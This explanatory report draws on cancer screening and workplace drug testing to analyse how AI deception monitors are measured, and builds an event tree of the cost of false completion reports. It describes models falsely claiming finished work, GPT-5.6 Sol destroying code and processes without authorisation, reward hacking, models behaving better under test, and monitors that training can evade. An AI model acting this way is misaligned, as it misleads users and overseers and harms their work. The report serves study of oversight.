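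A screening programme can find more cancers, and its patients can live longer after diagnosis, without preventing any deaths. This can happen in three ways.

Lead-time bias arises because survival is measured from diagnosis, and screening makes diagnosis earlier. Suppose a woman will die of breast cancer at 70. If she is diagnosed after noticing a lump at 67, she survives for three years after diagnosis. If screening finds the cancer at 63 and treatment makes no difference, she survives for seven. Among women like her, screening would raise five-year survival from 0% to 100%, even though they would all still die at 70.

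Length bias arises because slow-growing tumours are detectable for longer. In a hypothetical town, 10 fast and 10 slow cancers become visible on a mammogram each year. The fast ones cause symptoms after one year and the slow ones after four. On any given day there are 10 fast cancers to find and 40 slow ones, so a single round of screening finds mostly slow cancers. If 60% of fast cancers and 10% of slow ones are fatal whether or not they are treated early, 35% of all patients in the town die, but only 20% of those whose cancer the screening found.

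Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused harm. Suppose that without screening, 50 women in a group of 1,000 are diagnosed with breast cancer and 20 of them die of it. Screening then finds 10 more cancers, all harmless, and prevents no deaths. The share of diagnosed women who die of breast cancer falls from 40% to 33%, while 10 women have treatment they didn't need.

In all three examples, the number of deaths among everyone offered screening stays the same. The most convincing trials therefore assign people to screening at random and compare deaths from the disease in the two whole groups. Comparing women who chose to attend with those who didn't is weaker evidence, because the groups differ in other ways. The National Evaluation Team cites eight Western European studies of this kind, which found between 12% and 58% fewer breast cancer deaths among women who attended.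 Using its own computer model, the team estimates that the Dutch programme reduces breast cancer deaths by 33%.

Each bias could also affect figures on AI monitoring. OpenAI's security tool flagged its agents weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but the lead time didn't help because staff let the test continue. An auditor who looks at running agents at random moments is 60 times as likely to come across a deception that lasts an hour as one that lasts a minute. A developer can increase its count of detected deceptions by including trivial ones. To learn whether a monitor reduces harm, the developer could turn it on for a random half of tasks and compare the hours of work or the amount of data lost in each half.

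### How much overdiagnosis there is

Nobody can tell which women were overdiagnosed, because almost all women who are diagnosed get treatment. Researchers have to estimate the number by comparing how many cancers occur with and without screening, and their estimates differ widely. The National Evaluation Team used a model to estimate that there are 5 overdiagnoses and 16 prevented deaths for every 1,000 women who attend every Dutch screening. An independent British panel led by Michael Marmot estimated in 2012 that inviting 1,000 women to screening for 20 years would cause about 13 overdiagnoses and prevent about 4 deaths. The British estimate has roughly ten times as many overdiagnoses per death prevented.

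The figures differ partly because the British panel counted all women invited to screening, including some who never went. The choice of denominator matters even more when researchers report overdiagnosis as a percentage. Five overdiagnoses are 0.5% of 1,000 women, but about 7% of the cancers that screening would find in those women.

The length of follow-up also has a large effect on the estimate, because screening brings many diagnoses forward. Suppose that without screening a group of women would be diagnosed with 60 cancers by age 75 and 20 more by 85, while with screening they are diagnosed with 75 and then 10 more. Counting to age 75 gives 15 extra cancers, or 25%, but counting to 85 gives only 5, or 6%. In a 2012 review of European studies, Puliti and colleagues found estimates from 0% to 54% before correction for lead time and changes in women's underlying risk, and from 1% to 10%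 after correction.

Researchers also disagree about ductal carcinoma in situ, or DCIS, in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. The National Evaluation Team estimates that around half the DCIS found by screening would never have caused symptoms. Studies that leave out DCIS, or assume that more of it would become dangerous, therefore report less overdiagnosis.

### AI-supported reading in Sweden

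The MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over some of the radiologists' reading without causing more missed cancers. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the lower-risk images, and two read the highest-risk ones.

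AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. It also found 29% more cancers, at 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, as the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports. The researchers then followed the women for two years to count interval cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the results:

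| | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether AI support would raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI support therefore passed the test, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without.

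The improvement in sensitivity is harder to interpret because most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening, and only a small part from having fewer interval cancers, which appear in the two years after screening. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI support. Even if AI support had prevented no interval cancers, the 76 extra cancers found at screening would have raised sensitivity to 78.4%.

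Some of the extra cancers would probably have caused symptoms later, and finding those early may help, but others might never have caused any. According to the position paper, a real benefit is more likely because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up could help settle this, because if AI support mainly found cancers earlier, the women in that group should have fewer in later rounds.

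An AI developer could run a similar trial on its reviewers. It could randomly assign half of the monitor's flags to two reviewers each, and the other half to one or two depending on severity, then compare the problems discovered later in the two groups.

### A blood test for many cancers

The NHS-Galleri trial is a larger test of whether earlier detection improves outcomes. About 142,000 people in England, aged from 50 to their late seventies, took part. The researchers randomly selected some of them to be offered a yearly blood test, made by GRAIL, that screens for many kinds of cancer. The main goal was to reduce the number of cancers diagnosed at stage 3 or 4, when the disease is advanced and harder to cure.

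Full results came out at a cancer conference in mid-2026. The test did not significantly reduce stage 3 and 4 diagnoses combined, as The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* reports. Stage 4 diagnoses did fall. For 12 cancer types the researchers had chosen in advance, they fell by 22% in the second yearly round and 26% in the third, according to Clinical Lab Products' *Galleri Multi-Cancer Blood Test Reduces Stage IV Diagnoses*.

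These results are compatible if the test moved some diagnoses from stage 4 to stage 3. Suppose there would be 100 cancers at each of these stages without the test, and it finds 20 of the stage 4 cancers early enough to count as stage 3. Stage 4 diagnoses fall by 20%, but the total for the two stages is still 200. Charles Swanton, one of the trial's leaders, argues that fewer stage 4 diagnoses would greatly increase the number of patients doctors could hope to cure. But if the 20 patients die when they would have died without the test, it has only made their diagnosis earlier, an effect known as lead time.

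After GRAIL announced early results, Pulse quoted Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research as saying that secondary findings from a trial that missed its main goal should be treated as "hypothesis-generating, not proof of benefit". Houlston also questioned using stage at diagnosis to measure success. The fall in stage 4 cancers is encouraging, but only a fall in deaths would show that the test saves lives.

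### Where the comparison with AI fails

Finding a tumour helps only the woman who has it, so a screening programme that examined 1% of women would not help the other 99%. But all copies of an AI model share the same faults, and a developer who finds one in a single conversation can correct it for every user. Reading 1% of conversations may therefore be enough to fix a common fault. A monitor with low recall can still be very valuable if developers use what it finds to improve the model.

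A model may behave better when it recognises a test, whereas a tumour does not change because someone is looking for it. Correcting a model can also make its monitor less effective. Suppose a model produces 1,000 deceptions a week, and the monitor catches the 900 obvious ones and misses the 100 subtle ones. The developer trains the model on the flagged cases, which removes 850 of the obvious deceptions and none of the subtle ones. The model now deceives 150 times a week, but the monitor catches only 50 of these, so its recall has fallen from 90% to 33%. A developer who still assumed 90% recall would estimate about 56 deceptions a week.

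## Workplace drug testing

Unlike cancer screening, workplace drug testing has to detect something that the person tested may be trying to hide. Testing under US federal rules is poor at catching workers who prepare for it but very good at avoiding false alarms. A laboratory checks every suspicious result with a second, different kind of test, which removes almost all of the first test's false alarms. AI developers use a similar arrangement when they have one language model check another's flags, but the second check often isn't different enough from the first to work as well.

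### From selection to a verified result

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes the laboratory rules for federal agencies, which test about 275,000 urine samples a year. Transport regulators apply the same rules to workers such as truck drivers and train crews. Employers test people when they apply for a job, at random while they hold it, after accidents, and when a supervisor suspects drug use.

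Under HHS's *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2023), the collector splits the worker's urine into two bottles, A and B. The laboratory usually starts with an immunoassay on bottle A, a cheap test in which antibodies bind to a drug or to what the body turns it into. Antibodies can also bind to similar molecules, so a harmless medicine may produce a positive reading. If the reading is below a cut-off, the laboratory reports a negative result and stops testing.

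If the first test's reading reaches the cut-off, the laboratory tests more of the sample by mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by the masses of their fragments. This costs more but rarely confuses one substance with another. The laboratory reports a positive only if both tests are positive. HHS's *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2026) currently set the marijuana cut-offs at 50 nanograms per millilitre for the first test and 15 for the second. A sample with 40 nanograms per millilitre would normally pass because it is below the first cut-off, even though it is above the second.

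A physician with no financial ties to the laboratory then reviews each positive result and contacts the worker. If the worker has a valid prescription for the drug, the physician reports the result as negative. Eating poppy seeds, which can contain morphine, and breathing other people's marijuana smoke are not accepted explanations. A worker who disputes a positive result has 72 hours to ask for a second laboratory to test bottle B.

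### How many workers test positive

The table gives the share of workplace urine tests that were positive in 2025 at Quest Diagnostics, a large laboratory company (Quest Diagnostics, 2026). The first column covers workers in safety-sensitive jobs whom federal rules require employers to test.

| Reason for test | Federally required tests | Other US workers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random | 2.0% | 6.1% |
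| Job application | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| After an accident | 4.3% | 10.2% |
| Suspicion | 12.5% | 31.9% |
| All reasons | 2.2% | 5.5% |

In the first column, the positive rate is about six times as high among samples taken because a supervisor suspected drug use as among random samples, so the same laboratory test will have much higher precision on the suspicion-based samples.

According to Quest Diagnostics' *Drug use in the American workforce* (2019), these figures come from before the physician's review, so they include people with prescriptions. The Federal Transit Administration's *Prevention of Alcohol Misuse and Prohibited Drug Use in Transit Operations* (2026) reports a rate after review of 1.24% for transit workers in 2024. Quest's rate for random federal tests that year was 1.9%. Physicians' reversals may explain some of the gap, but transit workers may also use drugs less than the other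 workers in Quest's data.

Each transport regulator sets a minimum number of random drug tests per year, as a percentage of the workforce. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Random Testing Rates* gives 50% for truck drivers in 2025, and its *2026 DOT Random Testing Rates Notice* (2026) keeps that figure. The 2026 minimum is also 50% for transit workers and, under PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety*, for pipeline workers. The Federal Aviation Administration requires 25%. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Drug and Alcohol Testing* (2026) requires 25% for train crews and track workers, whose positive rates were below 1%, and 50% for mechanical staff, whose rate was above 1%.

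If an employer tests at a 50% annual rate and draws names monthly, each worker has about a 40% chance of at least one test in a year. The chance is below 50% because random selection picks some people more than once.

### Why the second test works

Suppose an employer tests 1,000 workers, of whom 40 use drugs. The first test has 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, so it flags 38 users and 48 of the 960 non-users. Its precision is 44%, meaning that 44% of the flagged workers use drugs, so an employer who acted on this test alone would punish more non-users than users.

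The second test has 99% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. On average, it confirms 37.6 of the 38 users and 0.05 of the 48 non-users. Precision rises to 99.9%, with one false positive for about every 20,000 workers tested, while overall recall falls from 95% to 94%.

With b for the share of users, r₁ and f₁ for the first test's recall and false-positive rate, and r₂ and f₂ for the second's, the precision of the two tests together is

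precision = (b × r₁ × r₂) ÷ (b × r₁ × r₂ + (1 − b) × f₁ × f₂)

The second test's rates must hold for the samples that the first test flagged. Those 48 innocent workers aren't typical, since their urine probably contains something that triggered the first test as a drug would. If it triggers the second test too, f₂ is far higher among them than among innocent workers in general. The table shows how much this matters.

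| Share of first test's false alarms that the second repeats | Innocent workers reported | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 98.7% |
| 10% | 4.8 | 89% |
| 50% | 24 | 61% |
| 100% | 48 | 44% |

If the second test repeats half of the false alarms, nearly two in five of the workers who test positive both times have not used drugs. If it repeats all of them, its only effect is to clear a few workers who have used drugs.

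A second test with a very low overall false-positive rate gives some protection against shared mistakes. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of all innocent workers, that would be about one person in 960. Even if the first test had flagged the same person, precision would be 97.5%. The second test could repeat half of the first test's false alarms only if its overall false-positive rate were at least 2.5%. Shared mistakes therefore reduce precision most when the second test is about as error-prone as the first, which is likely when both are language models.

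For example, in the earlier case of a billion turns with 1 in 100,000 deceptive, adding a second monitor raised precision from 0.09% to 7.5%, but only because its mistakes were unrelated to the first monitor's. If the second monitor repeated half of the first's false alarms, 8,100 true flags would remain among 5 million false ones, and precision would be 0.16%.

Using a model from another company as the second check may help less than a developer expects, because both models read the same transcript and the same ambiguous sentence can mislead both. In drug testing, the second test uses mass spectrometry, which measures a different property of the sample than the first test does. The nearest equivalent for a coding agent that says its tests passed is a program that searches the command log for the test run and its result. But even a check as good as the second drug test, which has 99% recall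 and repeats only 0.1% of the false alarms, would raise precision in this example only to 47%, because deception here is 4,000 times rarer than drug use in the example of 1,000 workers.

More chemical testing can't correct some mistakes. A worker who takes prescribed amphetamines will test positive on both tests because the drug is in the urine. The physician can prevent this false alarm by checking for a prescription, which neither test can detect. Similarly, a monitor might flag an agent for deleting files when the user had asked it to in an earlier conversation. A second model would need to see that conversation, or ask the user, to do better than the first.

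### Samples with known contents

A laboratory could make many mistakes without anyone noticing, since most workers who pass have no reason to complain. Federal agencies must therefore send it blind samples, whose contents they know and the laboratory doesn't. The collector labels these with invented initials and mixes them in with workers' samples. An agency must add at least 3 blind samples for every 100 from workers, up to 400 blind samples a year. About 75% of the blind samples contain no drugs, 15% contain at least one, and 10% imitate attempts to cheat.

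If the laboratory reports an unexpected result for a blind sample, the physician asks the laboratory, the supplier and the collector whether they made a mistake, because the error may lie in the sample itself. If nobody finds an obvious cause, the physician reports the case to HHS, which must investigate.

Laboratories also take proficiency tests every quarter. To keep its certification, a laboratory must have no false positives on them and correctly report at least 90% of the drugs over two rounds. HHS therefore tolerates false positives far less than misses, which suits a test that can lead to someone losing their job. A developer worried about an agent destroying data might prefer to accept more false positives in order to miss fewer cases.

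Blind samples are better at exposing a careless laboratory than at showing that errors are rare. An agency that sends the maximum of 400 includes about 300 without drugs. Even if the laboratory gets all 300 right, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three, about 200 times the rate for the two tests in the example. The blind samples that contain drugs are also fairly easy to detect, because their concentrations are 1.5 to 2 times the first test's cut-off, so they probably overstate recall on samples closer to the cut-off.

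An outside auditor could check an AI monitor in the same way, by adding transcripts with known contents to its normal traffic. Most should be honest, including some that look suspicious, and a few should contain disguised deception. The auditor could then follow each planted case through the first monitor, any second monitor and the human reviewers to find where it was missed. Planting cases only in the reviewers' queue can't show what the monitor fails to flag.

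Planting test cases is harder with transcripts than with urine samples. The planted transcripts must look like real traffic, or a monitor could learn to recognise them. If the monitor reads a model's hidden reasoning, an auditor can't plant a case from an ordinary user account and would need the developer's help. The developer would also have to remove the planted cases before publishing any rates. Under the federal proportions, it would add 3 planted transcripts per 100 real ones, and 15% of the planted ones would be deceptive. If the real deception rate were 1 in 100,000, there would be 450 planted deceptions for each real one.

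HHS also requires checks on the people who review and report results. A physician's staff may report negative results, but the physician must review at least 5% of them. Twice a year, physicians who work for federal agencies must list the laboratory positives that they changed to negative and give their reasons. An AI developer could similarly publish how often its reviewers overrule the monitor.

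### Florida's welfare applicants

In 2011 Florida began requiring a drug test from everyone who applied for Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, a cash benefit for poor families with children. A court suspended the testing after less than four months. In that time 4,046 applicants took a test and 108 of them (2.67%) tested positive, according to the appeals court opinion that found the law unconstitutional, *Lebron v. Secretary of the Florida Department of Children and Families* (Marcus, 2014).

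Welfare applicants in Florida paid for their own drug tests, and the state reimbursed those who passed. *Just as We Suspected* (2012), by the ACLU, which brought the case, reports that the state repaid $118,140 to 3,938 people. That is about $1,090 for each applicant who failed. The Root's *Florida Loses $46K in Welfare Drug Testing* reports that the state lost $45,780 after subtracting the benefits it saved. Neither figure includes the state's legal costs, which were at least $307,000 (Sherman, 2015, *Scott abandons promise to drug test welfare recipients*).

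Supporters of the law reached the opposite conclusion. The Foundation for Government Accountability's *First Quarter Results* estimated that taxpayers saved $1.8 million in three months, or about $30 for every dollar of repayments. It assumed a saving of $1,125 for each "drug-related denial", which implies about 1,600 denials. Only 108 people failed a test in the whole programme, so most of the 1,600 must have been applicants who never submitted a result. If only the 108 count, the savings fall to $121,500, which would barely cover the repayments and leave almost nothing for staff or lawyers.

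The dispute is therefore about 2,306 people who were otherwise eligible but did not complete their applications. The share of all eligible applicants who would have tested positive ranges from 1.7%, if none of these people used drugs, to 38%, if all of them did. The state argued that many were avoiding the test because they used drugs. The court replied that the state had no way to tell drug users from people who couldn't afford the test, couldn't get to a testing site or objected to testing on principle.

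In an earlier Florida study, conducted in 1999 and 2000, researchers gave 8,797 applicants a written questionnaire and required a urine test only from those whose answers suggested drug use. About 27% dropped out, and the dropout rate was about the same for people who passed each stage as for those who failed. In 2011, 36% of eligible applicants did not finish. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, but the new law may have put off some applicants, whether or not they used drugs.

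That study also needed far fewer tests to find each user. Of the 1,447 people who had to take the urine test, 335 (23%) failed, or about one in 4, compared with one in 37 in 2011. The questionnaire worked like the first monitor in a two-stage system, but it missed any users whose answers raised no suspicion.

Finding drug users did not clearly serve the law's purposes either. The state wanted to prepare applicants for work, among other aims, but the earlier study found no evidence that people who tested positive were less likely to find jobs. The base rate and the harm per case, which together determine expected harm, were both lower than the law's supporters had assumed.

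### How people change what a test measures

A laboratory's recall is the share of positive samples it detects, but an employer wants to know the share of drug-using workers a test will catch. Urine tests generally detect drugs taken in the past several days. Suppose a worker takes cocaine once a month and it stays detectable for three days. A random test has a 10% chance of falling in those days, so a laboratory that detects 94% of positive samples would catch about 9% of such workers with each test.

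People who know when they will be tested are more likely to pass, because they can stop using drugs in time. Florida's applicants could choose when to apply and then had ten days to pass, so the state's 2.67% positive rate probably understates drug use. Job applicants also know roughly when they will be tested, and outside the federal programme they test positive less often than workers chosen at random (5.0% compared with 6.1%). Last-minute abstinence can't be the whole explanation, because hair tests show a similar gap, with 15.1% of applicants and 21.0% of randomly chosen workers testing positive. Quest Diagnostics' *One in Five American Workers Tested Had a Positive Hair Drug Test* (2026) says that hair reflects about 90 days of use. Employers that test at random may also have different workers from those that test only applicants.

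Other people hand in a substitute, such as synthetic urine. Laboratories check for substitutes by measuring the sample's density and its level of creatinine, a waste product in normal urine. Among workers outside the federal programme, the share of samples that laboratories reported as substituted rose from 0.013% in 2021 to 0.11% in 2023, then fell to 0.03% in 2025. These figures include only detected attempts, so the fall could mean that fewer people cheated or that they bought better substitutes. HHS now allows for tests for other substances that real urine should contain, but as of March 2026 it had not authorised any of these tests for routine use.

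Stricter checks can also harm innocent people. Some medical conditions produce unusual urine that can look substituted, and federal rules treat a substituted sample as a refusal to take the test unless the worker has a medical explanation. *USDOT seeks public input on proposed changes to drug-testing procedures* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports on a petition for more medical review in these cases. Quest, which sells saliva tests, says saliva is harder to substitute. But *Drug-Testing Changes Keep Trucking Waiting* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that trucking companies still can't use saliva tests to meet federal requirements, partly because of delays in certifying laboratories.

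People can also avoid the test. HHS counts a job applicant who fails to appear as having refused, despite objections that some have taken another job. Drug users who never apply to employers that test don't appear in the figures. Quest's positive rate for all workers fell from 12.7% in 1989 to 3.5% in 2012, and was 4.3% in 2025. Testing may have persuaded many people to stop using drugs, but the rate could also have fallen because users worked elsewhere or learned how to pass. Similarly, a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will have a lower measured deception rate.

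These distortions can also reduce the amount of testing. The Federal Transit Administration may halve its random testing rate, from 50% to 25%, if fewer than 1% of tests are positive for two years. If 10% of a workforce took cocaine once a month, as in the earlier example, only about 0.9% of random tests would be positive, so the agency could still cut testing.

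## From false reports of finished work to an estimate of harm

As with Florida's drug tests, an estimate of the harm from an AI model's deception depends on how often it happens and how much harm each case does. OpenAI has measured the frequency of one common deception, in which a model falsely claims to have completed a task or answered a question. After its release, GPT-5.4 did this in 259 of every 100,000 replies, or about 2.6 million times per billion replies.

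The harm from each false report is much less certain, and an analyst has to estimate it from surveys, reported incidents and assumptions. The estimate below is about $3 million per billion replies in the middle case, $26,000 in the low case and $544 million in the high case.

### Which replies to count

The rate applies only to eligible replies, meaning replies like those Williams and colleagues sampled from ChatGPT's reasoning models. The sample excluded conversations with attached files, Enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex, among other things.

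Multiplying GPT-5.4's rate by ChatGPT's total traffic would be wrong because the service runs several models at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes an August update that gave Free and Go users one new model for everyday chats and Plus and Pro users another, while Codex stayed on earlier versions. Applying GPT-5.4's rate to all 2.5 billion daily messages would give 6.5 million false reports a day. If only a tenth of replies were eligible (an assumed share), the estimate would fall to about 650,000 a day, and ChatGPT would take four days to produce a billion eligible replies.

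The excluded traffic also contains false reports, possibly at a higher rate. When a user attaches a spreadsheet and asks for corrections, the model can falsely claim to have made them, and coding agents get tasks like this constantly. Each of these uses needs its own false-report rate and estimate of harm.

### From a false report to a loss

An event tree starts with one event and branches at each later step according to what happens next. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the first large-scale use of the method as the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic nuclear accident.

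Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to check every reference in a document, and it says it has done so after checking half. A user who opens the references anyway isn't relying on the claim. Another user relies on it, but a colleague spots a bad reference before publication, so they find out in time. A third publishes the document, and the unchecked references all turn out to be correct, so no loss follows. Only a user who gets past all three points with a bad reference suffers a loss, which could be anything from an embarrassing correction to a lost contract. The calculation is

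expected loss = false reports × share relied on × share discovered too late × share that then cause a loss × average loss

Each share applies only to the cases left after the previous step. The tree counts every false report as a separate chance of loss. If the model repeats one false claim in three replies, the tree counts three chances instead of one, and the estimate is too high.

### How often people rely on the claim

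Most people say they check AI output at least sometimes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they checked rarely or never. The share who always check may be higher for work. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 47.7% of participants said they always verify work-related output.

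These are shares of people, but the event tree requires a share of false reports. They also mostly describe checks on facts. A quarter of the people in Kelley and colleagues' survey compared answers with other sources, such as a search engine, but a user can't find out from a search engine whether ChatGPT read all 40 pages of a contract. Another 11% checked when a result looked suspicious, but a false report of finished work may look exactly like a true one.

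People may also check less when the output looks complete. Anthropic (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude for its AI Fluency Index. When Claude produced something like a document or code, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning. They may have checked outside the conversation, for instance by running the code. Trust also matters. In an experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot's first answer was wrong.

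None of this gives a figure for reliance on false reports, so the estimate assumes that users rely on 20% of them in the low case, 40% in the middle case and 70% in the high case.

### Whether they find out in time

People notice many chatbot errors. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81% of respondents said they had come across inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. But we can't tell from the survey what share of errors people notice, because someone who received ten false answers and noticed one would give the same reply as someone who received one and noticed it.

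Users can also discover errors too late. Some described doing so when Anthropic asked 129 participants in its Claude Academy courses how they check Claude's work. The biggest obstacle to checking was a lack of expertise in the subject.

Incidents from OpenAI's own use of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the timing matters. OpenAI describes one in which the model wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. When challenged, it found that its script contained the expected answer. The error was still in a draft, so this case probably ends at the second step of the tree. In another incident, a user told the model to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). It couldn't find them, so, without asking, it killed active processes and removed working copies of code on three others. It stopped when the user objected, but unsaved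 work on one machine may already have been lost.

The second incident was an unauthorised action, not a false report, so it doesn't belong in this tree. But it suggests that users of coding agents have less time to discover a mistake than chatbot users do. OpenAI advises people to supervise GPT-5.6's coding work, especially on long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* questions how well this protects users who can't tell a merge from a rebase (two ways of combining code changes).

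The estimate assumes that 10%, 30% or 60% of the false reports users rely on are never discovered or are discovered too late to prevent any damage.

### What a false report costs

Collections of real incidents show that deception by AI models can do damage, but they can't give an average loss. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched 183,420 transcripts shared on X. They found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that involved scheming or related behaviour, such as ignoring direct instructions or lying to users. Many caused real harm, but none was catastrophic.

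At GPT-5.4's rate, a billion eligible replies contain thousands of times as many false reports as that. Either most false reports do little harm or hardly anyone posts about them, and we can't tell from the collection which is true. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that databases built from news stories are also biased towards events that are novel, emotional or deadly.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the evaluation organisation METR, has a different bias. Of its 24 incidents from public sources, 21 come from Anthropic's recent system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that disclosed more incidents would therefore appear to have a worse record.

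So the last two steps rest on the assumptions that 5%, 20% or 50% of the false reports discovered too late cause a loss, and that the average loss is $10, $50 or $1,000. At $40 an hour, those losses equal 15 minutes, 75 minutes and 25 hours of work.

### Low, middle and high cases

The table combines these assumptions for a billion eligible replies.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
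| False reports | 2,591,000 | 2,591,000 | 2,591,000 |
| User relies on the report | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| User finds out too late or never | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| A loss follows | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Number of losses | 2,600 | 62,000 | 544,000 |
| Average loss | $10 | $50 | $1,000 |
| Total loss | $26,000 | $3.1 million | $544 million |

In the middle case, users rely on 400 of every 1,000 false reports, discover 120 of those too late, and suffer a loss from 24. The average cost is $1.20 per false report. The high total is 21,000 times the low one, although all three cases use the same measured deception rate.

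The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Assumption changed | Total at low value | Total at high value |
|---|---:|---:|
| User relies on the report | $1.6 million | $5.4 million |
| User finds out too late or never | $1.0 million | $6.2 million |
| A loss follows | $0.8 million | $7.8 million |
| Average loss | $0.6 million | $62 million |

The average loss per false report affects the estimate far more than any other input. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. A fall of that size from GPT-5.4's rate would reduce the middle estimate from $3.1 million to $2.2 million. A better estimate of the average loss would therefore help much more than a more accurate deception rate.

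The four assumptions are unlikely to all be at their low values, or all at their high values, at once. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) allows for this with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Suppose each range in the table has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the errors are unrelated, and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The total then has a 90% chance of falling between about $230,000 and $62 million. The median is $3.8 million, but a few very high draws pull the mean up to about $16 million. An analyst who reported only the mean would have an 80% chance of overstating the total.

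### When stakes affect checking

The links themselves are probably related, even if their errors are not. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), people said they were more likely to verify an answer if a mistake would have serious consequences. This would make the average loss among unchecked reports lower than the average among all reports.

Suppose 90% of false reports could each cost $10 and the other 10% could each cost $500. Users rely on half of the $10 reports and a tenth of the $500 reports. The average potential loss is $59 and the average reliance is 46%, so multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of about $27 per report. The correct expected loss is $9.50, because users rely less often on the reports that could cost more.

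The opposite could happen in specialist work, where errors are expensive and users lack the knowledge to catch them. If users relied on 90% of the expensive reports, the correct figure would be $49.50, but multiplying the averages would give $32. A developer could avoid this error by estimating each link separately for different kinds of task, such as homework, business documents and code.

### Rare large losses

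An average loss of $50 could mean that nearly every loss is about $50, or that most are trivial and a few are enormous. In the second case, the average is very hard to measure.

Suppose 1 loss in 10,000 costs $1 million and the rest cost $50 each. The true average is $150. The middle case has about 62,000 losses, of which about six would be large. Those six would cost about $6 million, about twice as much as all the others combined. A researcher who studied 1,000 losses would have a 90% chance of seeing no large ones, and would probably report an average of $50.

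A developer could learn a lot about the earlier links by contacting the users who received 1,000 randomly chosen false reports. It could estimate, to within about three percentage points, the share of reports that users relied on. But it would find only about 24 losses, and the chance that at least one of them was a million-dollar loss would be 0.24%. To learn about the largest losses, the developer would need other sources, such as insurance claims or investigations of individual accidents.

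The best precaution also depends on the rare, large losses. In this example, halving the rate of false reports would reduce the total from $9.3 million to $4.7 million. Backups and spending limits that prevented only the million-dollar losses would reduce it to $3.1 million, even though more than 99.9% of the individual losses would still happen.

### Failures shared by every copy

Two models that each cause an average of ten failures a year can require different precautions. If the first model's failures are independent, it will have between 5 and 15 in about 92% of years, and almost never more than 20. The second model has a 1% chance each year of a fault that causes 1,000 failures at once, and otherwise has none, so it has a 90% chance of going ten years without a failure.

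The company that runs the first model can budget for about ten repairs a year and learn from each one. For the second model, past costs are useless as a guide. The company needs a way to withdraw that model quickly, and enough money and staff for an emergency that will probably never happen. Releasing the model to a few customers first would also help, because an early fault would affect fewer of them.

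The second model will do less harm in most years, but its expected harm can be higher even though it averages the same number of failures. Suppose engineers can repair 50 failures a day, and each failure costs $1,000 for every day or part of a day until it is repaired. Ten failures cost $10,000. A thousand failures take 20 days to repair and cost $10.5 million, so a 1% chance of them has an expected cost of $105,000, more than ten times the $10,000.

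All copies of a language model share the same faults, which is why calculator hacking appeared across ChatGPT with GPT-5.1. If many customers gave a model the same job, it could falsely report to all of them that the work was finished. For example, a thousand companies might ask a model to install an urgent security update, and it might report success to all of them when the installation had failed. They would not notice a problem until an attacker used the unpatched flaw against all of them.

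A deception rate measured over a few weeks can't show whether failures will occur separately or together. A developer could look for signs that they occur together by checking whether false reports rise among many users on the same day, after a change to the model's instructions, or when a particular tool breaks.

### How risk models treat frequency and severity

Researchers who build quantitative risk models for AI also have to combine common small losses with rare large ones. Murray and colleagues developed their method for AI-assisted cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds at every step, and the damage from each successful attempt. For each factor, experts give a best guess, a plausible range, and their confidence that the true value falls within it. A simulation then turns these estimates into results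 such as an X% chance of more than $Y in damage a year.

The method covers frequency in detail but extreme losses less fully. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average loss, not the spread of individual losses. They expect the method to underestimate total risk where a few huge losses dominate, and recommend modelling those separately.

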